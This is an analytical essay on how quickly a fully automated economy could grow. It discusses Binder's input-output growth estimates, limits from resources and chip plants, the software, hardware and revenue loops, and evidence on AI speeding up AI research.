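Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the coal that goes into steel. Dx replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. B is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so industries growing at rate g must add gBx of capital each year.

With only one industry, these grids of numbers become single numbers. Suppose that for every dollar of output, the industry uses up 50 cents of its own product and spends 6 cents on replacing worn capital. The remaining 44 cents can go into expansion, and it takes 60 cents of capital to produce another dollar a year. So A = 0.5, D = 0.06, B = 0.6, and

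g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.06) / 0.6 = 0.44 / 0.6 = 0.73 a year

This rate compounds continuously, so output doubles in ln 2 / 0.73 = 0.95 years, or about 11 months.

Industries that need a lot of capital grow much more slowly. If a dollar of yearly output required $3 of capital, and 15 cents' worth of that capital wore out each year, the growth rate g would be 0.35 / 3 = 0.12 and doubling would take about six years. Power generation is closer to this case than to the first.

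With hundreds of industries, the equation becomes

(I − A − D)^−1 Bx = x/g

In a connected industrial economy, only one mix of industries lets them all grow together at the maximum rate. 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left, and x is the matching eigenvector. The mix excludes industries that don't help make other industries' inputs, so this economy makes many machine tools and no toys.

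### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder applied this method to US data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation uses official 2017 tables that divide the economy into 398 industries, and data on how much capital industries own and how fast it wears out. Private companies owned about $27 trillion of productive capital. Binder added $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry depends on them.

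Binder then replaced all workers with two new industries, robots and compute. Each robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, mainly because it works more hours. The robots' control software and the AI that replaces office workers both run in data centres. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment, and replaces about 130 workers.

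The table shows Binder's growth rates per year. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| | Plants used as now | Round the clock, with downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute have a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
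| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the economy doubles in 3.0 years at current plant use, 2.2 years with round-the-clock production and 1.2 years if no plant ever stops. Binder expects the doubling time of an automated economy to be between the last two figures. Robots can work at night, but furnaces still need repairs and cutting tools still wear out.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In the one-industry example, suppose new capital starts working six months after builders use the materials. To sustain a growth rate of g, builders must start enough capital for the larger economy that will exist six months later, so g must satisfy g × e^(0.5g) = 0.73. The delay lowers g from 0.73 to 0.56. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders use materials gradually, a six-month average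 wait corresponds to about a year of construction.

Consumption has the largest effect. Binder estimates it with the Ramsey model, which economists use to work out how much a society would choose to save:

growth = (g − ρ) / η

ρ is how much people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The bottom row of the table fits a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. At current plant use, for example, the growth rate is (0.45 − 0.10) / 1.5 = 0.23. To grow at that rate, the economy would reinvest about half of what it could put into growth. Americans now consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

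In an article published in August, Binder gives a shorter doubling time, 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half its output. Full reinvestment would cut that to ten months, which matches the table only before the allowances for costlier mining and construction delays. With those allowances, the round-the-clock growth rate is 0.59 per year. Reinvesting only half of output halves that rate, which gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

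The results don't seem specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data. The rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures looked unreliable. The US rate was 0.54 on this data, compared with 0.61 on the more detailed tables.

### How much of the economy would be AI infrastructure?

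Robots and data centres would make up very little of this fast-growing economy. In Binder's calculation without mining costs or delays, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The pace of growth therefore depends mostly on how quickly ordinary factories, mills and power plants can produce more of themselves.

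The share for data centres depends on how much compute it takes to match a human brain, which is very uncertain. Binder's central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations per second (one petaflop per second), but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At that estimate, each H100 replaces about 16 workers. If the work took 100 times as much compute, a whole server would replace only 1.3 workers. Binder assumes each worker costs $70,000 a year, so the server would take almost five years to pay for itself.

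Binder also tested tenfold increases in both the price of robots and the compute needed per worker. The growth rate at current plant use fell from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time rose from 1.2 years to 2.1. The August article says that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, although an economy that doubled every two years would still grow far faster than any large economy ever has.

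### Minerals, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would force mines to use poorer deposits. Copper is a good test because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that in an economy twice as large, new mines would use ore with about 0.37% copper and need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain 0.15% copper and mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne.

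In rock containing less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting them from richer ore. But manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which is abundant, long before they needed to mine such rock. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

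Metals therefore have little effect on the growth rate. If every mine and well needed twice as much capital, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.70, mostly because of oil and gas. If they needed five times as much, it would fall to 0.50.

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can still recover about 1,500 billion. Building a second economy of today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Growing to five times today's size would take at least 2,500 billion, so industry would have to run on something other than oil.

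Binder modelled a switch to electricity using the costs expected in 2030. With round-the-clock production, the growth rate would be 0.50 if all the power came from nuclear plants and 0.45 if it all came from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Solar without storage would give 0.68, but factories could not run at night. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage was far too little for a reliable supply, Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

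The main table probably doesn't include enough of this cost. Its figure of 0.70 for costlier mining and energy is close to the rate for solar power without storage. An economy that had used up its cheap oil and avoided coal and gas to protect the climate would grow more slowly, perhaps doubling every three to four years once people consumed part of the output.

Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources differently. In one of their models, the economy needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, so growth eventually depends on technology:

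output growth = technology growth / (1 − s)

where s is the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can reproduce. If only capital is reproducible and earns 33% of income, technology that improves by 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If machines could replace all labour, s would rise to 95% and the same technology would give growth of 20%, enough to double output every three and a half years.

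In this model, growth would eventually stop if technology stopped improving. Binder's calculation has no such limit, because materials can become more expensive but never run out, so it is more reliable for the first few doublings than for much later ones. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources will not be the main limit, because past economies found substitutes and better ways to mine. That is reasonable, but no past economy had to do so while doubling every year or two.

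### The first doubling is the slowest

The American economy is poorly suited to making more of itself because it produces many consumer goods and services but little machinery, little metal and hardly any robots. Binder built a second model to estimate how long it would take to change this.

The model divides the economy into 71 industries. At every point in time, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more, to reach the fastest-growing mix. The planner can't let consumption fall below today's level. New factories have to be built from the output of existing ones, so an industry can grow only as fast as its suppliers allow.

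Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small that the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need. Construction takes longer. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power plants need so much capital. Since everything else runs on electricity, Binder treats its output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size.

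If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes six months to start working, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years. It doubles again 2.3 years later, because by then the economy has enough machinery and construction capacity. If the economy invests only 30% of its output and new capital takes a year to start working, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

All these figures assume plants run round the clock from the first day. If plants ran only as much as they do now, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even with no construction delays and no growth in consumption. Doubling in four to five years is therefore plausible only if automation also lets existing factories and mines work many more hours.

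The amount of early investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. At 13% of GDP, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. At 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing less than a hundredth as much delays the doubling by only about seven years, because most of the automated economy's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

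### How quickly could robots multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar used two other methods to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. The first compared the output of factories with their value. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value had gone into building more factories, doubling them would have taken about two years.

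Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Wages make up roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and robots would also cost money, so the true time could be longer. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI managers might make them two to four times as productive, though this last adjustment is the largest and has the least evidence behind it. They settle on a year or less.

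Their second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on the maker spreading the cost of a factory over many years. If a factory normally pays for itself over ten years and the number of robots has to double in one, each robot must cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. Allowing for this, and for the extra expense of building factories quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour might then lower it to about one year.

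*The Industrial Explosion* gives about a year as its main estimate of how long the number of robots would take to double, but its appendix concludes that doubling would probably take "a few years" at first. The longer figure fits past experience better. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was strong.

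A robot can therefore pay for itself much sooner than the total stock of robots can double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the stock could grow faster than robots' earnings allow, because such high returns would attract outside investors. This would help early on, while investors could still buy machines and materials from the rest of the economy. Once the automated economy was larger than the rest of the economy, it would have to make nearly all of its own inputs.

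The threshold from Zaccone and colleagues gives another way to judge these numbers. If robots last ten years, their number can double every year only if each one adds about eight others over its life, while also doing its share of the mining, chipmaking and power generation. For their number to double every three years, each would have to add 3.3.

Growth might speed up with experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and growth becomes twice as fast after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. If this continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many robots within six years, so the pattern has to break down before then.

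Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an automated economy has to make its own steel and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that industry has an advantage over fruit flies, since evolution can't make a large sacrifice now to build infrastructure that allows faster growth later.

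### Faster growth with different methods

The 2017 tables describe factories designed for people, and Binder thinks they understate how fast an automated economy could grow. Later parts of the series estimate that such an economy could double every four to eight months if it redesigned production with current or past technology.

The most secure part of this estimate is the gain from removing what companies buy only because they employ people, such as offices, payroll services and drivers' cabs. If builders also work as fast as the best do now, this raises the round-the-clock growth rate to 0.88 a year. Further gains come from bringing average plants closer to the best ones and from building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, because it is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all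 of its life.

Old production methods could also be useful. American steel mills used more workers and less machinery per tonne in 1947 than they do now. Companies replaced the workers with machines because wages were rising. If robot labour cost less than a tenth of a human wage, the older method could be cheaper again and would tie up less capital. Binder calculates that the US economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947.

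These gains are much less certain than the original calculation. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied the figures for how far companies could economise on each type of equipment, and Binder says no measurements support them. Energy may also prevent the fastest growth. Because of the energy cannibalism described earlier, an economy that ran on solar panels could double every four months only if each panel took less than six months to generate the energy used to make it.

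### Could chip plants keep up?

The most detailed objection concerns advanced chips. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States imagines that AI can suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) The engineer estimates that global capacity to make the most advanced chips would then grow by 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. At those rates, capacity would take more than four years to double, even with capable humanoid robots.

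Robots would add little to chip production because advanced chip plants are already automated, apart from maintenance and repairs. New plants take two to four years to build, and they need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Each machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up in a plant. Engineers then have to find out why some of the chips don't work. AI could analyse the defects almost immediately, but each test needs real silicon wafers, which can take months to pass through thousands of steps.

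The engineer calls the estimate of 17% to 18% "ultimately a guess". It also covers only two to three years, when growth would still be in its slow early phase even in Binder's model. Over a longer period, an automated economy could build more factories for ASML and its suppliers. It could also run many more tests at once, even if it couldn't shorten every test.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar concern. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips make up too little of the economy's capital to hold back growth for long, and that the economy can start more chip plants if they take longer to build. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and conceded that a chip bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector".

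The data make this quite likely. Official capital figures are broken down into only about 70 broad industry groups, so the model gives a chip plant the average capital needs of its group, which also includes much simpler electronics. An advanced chip plant can cost $10 billion to $25 billion. If such a plant needed three times as much capital per dollar of output as the group average, the model would not show it.

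A shortage of new chip plants might not matter immediately, because AI can use a growing share of the chips that existing plants make. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity had been doubling roughly every ten months, far faster than chip plants were expanding, partly because the chips improved. That pace can't continue once AI uses most of the advanced chip production. After that, an automated economy would have to rely on better chip designs, more efficient software or older types of chips, which are easier to make in large numbers.

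### Weak points in the calculation

Binder measures each industry's capital by its current value after depreciation. A ten-year-old press may have depreciated by half and still stamp as many parts as a new one. In that case, its current value understates the cost of building the same capacity again. In the one-industry example, if the true capital requirement were 90 cents instead of 60, the growth rate would fall from 0.73 to 0.49. The size of this error depends on how much less old machines produce, which the tables don't show.

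The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it uses. This is sensible for the long run, since the world as a whole can't import anything, and other rich countries have similar growth rates. It is less realistic for the first few years, because the United States imports many of its servers and much of its electrical equipment. The transition model holds net imports at their present level while American industry expands. In reality, American companies would have to either build industries the country largely lacks or compete for foreign machinery with everyone else who was automating.

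The transition model also leaves out queues, such as the years that buyers now wait for transformers. It gives all new capital the same delay, based on how long construction and installation take. Leaving out queues makes sense only once the economy can quickly build more transformer factories.

The model's largest assumption is that full automation is available from the start, in the form of $30,000 robots that can do any physical job. No such robot exists today at any price. If people still had to do some of the work, the limits on partial automation described earlier would apply. Binder expects the adoption of new technology to delay rapid growth by only a few years, and calls this a rounding error because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But for a company planning a power plant now, a delay of a few years could determine whether the investment is profitable.

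A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, made the fair comment that the analysis shows that rapid growth is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. Binder himself writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

### Who would want so much, and who would allow it?

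Another reader asked who would buy the output of an economy that kept doubling, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Consumers could absorb the first few doublings. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, growth would need another purpose. Commenters suggested arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology or religion, neither of which has an obvious limit.

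Competition could also keep investment high when consumers want little more. Suppose two countries start with equal economies that can grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A government worried about its neighbour's weapons factories would find that difference hard to ignore.

Binder makes a similar argument about regulation. If one American state banned automated factories, the factories would move to another. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail if any other country with enough resources allowed them.

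This argument is stronger for factories in general than for the AI that would run them. Binder writes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but only ASML now makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and only a few companies can use them. Governments that control those companies could slow automation in many other countries, at least until someone copied the equipment. Local decisions can also cause long delays, as with the pauses on new grid applications in Denmark and the Netherlands.

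## Can better software and rising revenue make up for slow construction?

Better software can make up for slow construction for a while by getting more work out of chips that are already running. This may not last long, because AI research also needs a lot of compute. Rising revenue lets AI companies bid for more chips, turbines and electricians, but someone still has to supply them.

### Four loops at different speeds

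AI can add to its own capacity by improving software, chip technology or chip production, or by earning money to invest. The times below are rough estimates.

| Loop | What it needs | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Researchers or AI agents, data, and compute for experiments | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | Engineers or AI agents, test chips, and plants that can make the new design | One to three years |
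| Chip production | Builders or robots, chipmaking machines, materials and power | Two to four years for a new plant |
| Revenue | Paying customers or willing investors, and suppliers with spare capacity | Months to raise the money, then at least 18 to 36 months to build a data centre |

The software loop is the only one that can run without new construction. But however quickly AI researchers finish their work, they still have to wait for the next model to finish training. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when research is very productive, the length of this development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on one another.

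Better software can also improve every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterward. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment and the wider economy affect each other, includes this difference. It measures "effective compute", the amount of computing hardware multiplied by software efficiency.

Suppose all construction stopped for a year and no new chips were added. GATE assumes that around 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete annually. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which means software efficiency triples. Effective compute would then rise to 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 times its original level.

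This is probably too optimistic, because the tripling happened while companies were also rapidly adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many new methods apparently help only when more compute is available. If a halt in construction cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, effective compute would rise by just 5%. These estimates are also for training, and the cost of running a finished model may fall at a different rate.

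In the earlier labour model, software that doubles the work each unit of automated capacity can do also doubles the labour it frees. But most of the extra work would be desk work, so the number of apprenticeships would still limit the supply of electricians.

More efficient software could also reduce the number of data centres that companies need. So far, companies have used the efficiency gains to do more with AI, and they have kept building. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

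### Growing and accelerating

Much of the research on these loops tests whether AI progress would accelerate, a stricter test than whether it would continue. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a number called r, the number of times output doubles when total input doubles. If r is 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If r is 2, doubling the input quadruples the output, so the growth rate doubles. Human population growth accelerated like this for centuries. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

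This r is different from the reproduction number R. Machines with an R of 2 and an r of 1 would sustain their own growth, but they would multiply at the same rate every year.

Forethought judged how likely each loop would be to produce acceleration by itself once AI had fully automated the work involved:

- Software: about 50%. Past gains in efficiency imply an r of about 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best way to allocate resources. After adjustments for better capabilities and limited compute, one estimate for AI research is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.
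- Chip technology: about 65%. The historical figure is about 5, or 3 if thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to hardware research. Better chips also allow smarter models, which might double it to 6. Forethought then cut it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and a little further because some experts think current chips are near their physical limits.
- Chip production: about 80%. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip plants, so r starts at about 1. Any improvement in robot technology pushes it higher, while scarcer raw materials pull it down.

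Forethought's figure is about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and leaves out regulation and other human obstacles.

The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the furthest from existing. It needs robots that can build and run a chip plant from start to finish, and each cycle takes the longest of the three loops. It could accelerate from a very slow start, so the 80% figure is compatible with little extra compute for many years. The software loop could be much faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI systems able to do all AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power.

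### Research that speeds up other research

Forethought drew on mathematical work by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. In April 2026, they published a fuller model with Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treats research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let programmers test more software. In each field, ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

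Their condition for explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps getting faster, uses a grid of percentages. Each entry is the increase in one field's yearly progress when the level of technology in some field rises by 1%. These numbers are invented:

| | 1% better software | 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly software progress | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Yearly hardware progress | +0.4% | +0.7% |

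Software or hardware improving alone would slow down, because a 1% improvement in either raises its own further progress by only 0.7%. But if both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%. This is more than the 1% needed to maintain the growth rate, so the growth rate rises. The largest eigenvalue of this grid is 1.1, and growth is explosive when that number is above 1.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields. The simulation reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. In practice, some physical limit would have to constrain growth before then.

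The result is striking because 5% is such a small figure. AI wouldn't have to take over chip research, since better software and extra money would help the people who still did most of it. But hardware would have to keep improving, and the extra money would have to produce useful research equipment quickly enough. The simulation doesn't include delivery times or shortages of electricians. In Virginia, planning a data centre and connecting it to the electrical grid takes about seven years, longer than the simulation takes to reach a singularity.

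Such delays would postpone explosive growth but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. They matter less if most of the early gains come from software running on existing chips. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence for the large potential effect of modest automation in several fields than for the likely date of explosive growth.

### Is the software loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's present strength. They follow it through three steps. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its result when its input changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress accelerates without more human researchers or compute if the product is above 1:

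return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term, about 6.5, comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. At that value, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. Those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort for progress to accelerate, so each point must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic, differ by one point.

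The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, and engineering is only part of research, so the true figure for this period may be well below 9%.

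However, 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold increase came from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of AI development, that software efficiency has improved tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is useful for identifying what AI companies would need to measure,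 but the data are too weak to establish whether they are above or below the threshold.

An acceleration could also be brief. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, and progress may stall when those improvements run out.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become extremely good at improving its own training code while learning little about fitting pipes. That progress would increase effective compute but do little to speed up construction.

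### What money can buy

The 15% threshold applies when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a model in which better AI raises output, which pays for more compute and data. Output can mean GDP or one company's revenue. New compute rises in proportion to output, so 10% more revenue buys 10% more new compute each year. The model includes no waiting time and no limit on the number of builders or the supply of transformers.

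This is reasonable for a single company, which can hire electricians away from other projects without raising wages much, but it describes the whole industry poorly when every company is expanding. If companies could buy only 5% more new compute with 10% more revenue because prices rose, the loop through compute would be half as strong. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate this larger model, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

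Revenue at AI companies has grown around threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data, but the laboratories have paid for their spending more with money from investors, who expect future returns, than with sales. A rough calculation suggests why. The earlier figures for a one-gigawatt data centre were $30 billion for hardware that lasts five years and $14 billion for everything else, which lasts twenty. Replacing what wears out therefore costs $6.7 billion a year. Suppose the site earns $15 billion a year after power, staff and other running costs. The remaining $8.3 billion would buy another 0.19 gigawatts, so the company could expand by 19% a year from its own earnings. The world's AI computing capacity has been more than tripling each year. Better chips account for part of that growth, but earnings on this scale could not pay for the rest.

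Investors can fill the gap as long as they expect large profits later. The revenue loop therefore depends partly on expectations, because when models improve, investors pay for more data centres before customers have paid for the existing ones. But investment can't grow this way indefinitely. If AI spending began at 1% of GDP and tripled every year, it would exceed the economy's entire starting GDP in just over four years.

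AI could postpone that limit by making the economy grow faster, but company surveys showed little sign of this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten of whom reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Revenue is also an incomplete measure of AI's value, since people often get more benefit from a chatbot than they pay for.

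### How GATE represents scarce equipment and energy

GATE comes closer to the problem of slow construction, because compute costs more when companies try to add it quickly. Rearranging its equation gives the average price of new compute as a multiple of the normal price:

price multiple = ((1 + au)^χ − 1) / (χau)

Here u is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a sets how sensitive prices are to speed, and χ sets how sharply they rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and an invented value of 1 for a, the price per unit is about 1.2 times normal when 20% is added to the stock, 2.3 times when 100% is added, and 4.3 times when 200% is added, so extra spending still buys more compute, but less per dollar.

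GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive, which is more realistic than letting compute rise in step with output. Epoch AI justifies this partly by noting that chip plants take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. But GATE represents that wait as a higher price, so a company that pays enough can always expand immediately. Real companies can buy a place in the queue for turbines, but no amount of money will turn a first-year apprentice into a qualified electrician by next month. The model also combines everything that makes rapid expansion expensive into one price curve, so it treats a shortage of electricians the same way as a shortage of memory chips.

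GATE treats energy differently, limiting usable compute according to how much heat the Earth can shed without harmful warming. The limit is 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, based on the most efficient chips that current technology could allow and 1% of the solar energy that reaches the planet. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so it would take almost seven quadrillion of them to reach the limit. Long before then, companies would have to find enough power plants and grid connections. In GATE, a shortage of either can slow growth only by raising the price of new compute.

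### Does AI research run out of compute?

Slow construction could also weaken the software loop, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists compute for experiments and data for training as two possible limits on software progress. Better thinking could ease the compute limit by replacing some experiments. A good researcher might choose ten promising tests instead of running a hundred, or try an idea on a small model and predict how it would work on a large one. But some methods work well on small models and fail on large ones, and finding this out takes a large experiment.

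Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily research labor can substitute for compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. They measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response, and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of compute.

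They then allowed for the growing size of the best models. Researchers may need a certain number of experiments near the size of the latest model, and each of those uses more compute every year. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. In theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, doubling the number of researchers without running more large experiments would produce no extra progress.

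The two estimates conflict because they define the price of compute differently. The price of a single calculation fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Under both definitions, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. They appear to be switching to something cheaper if the price is measured per calculation, but paying more for something they can't do without if it is measured per experiment.

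The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the results from both versions could be wrong, and those from the second could be badly wrong.

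If σ is above 1, AI could set off an explosion in software progress with a fixed number of chips, as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, that would require each discovery to make the next one much easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

The number of AI researchers may also be a poor measure of what they can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in a common type of model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it can do with a given amount of compute. More efficient software lets a company run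 more copies of an AI researcher, but perhaps none of them can do the task holding up the work.

### What the laboratories have found

Evidence from inside AI companies is more recent, but it comes largely from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, so this doesn't mean that AI could do 46% of all their work.

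The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Writing this code could do more to make up for slow construction, because better code lets each chip serve more people. Monitoring is useful too, since a failed training run can waste a lot of compute.

AI assistance also uses compute that a company could otherwise sell. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The cost to OpenAI is lower than the list price, but a shortage of chips would force it to choose between giving compute to its researchers and selling it to customers.

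The research organisation METR concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is stronger evidence than a staff survey, because METR is independent and had access to internal information, but outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

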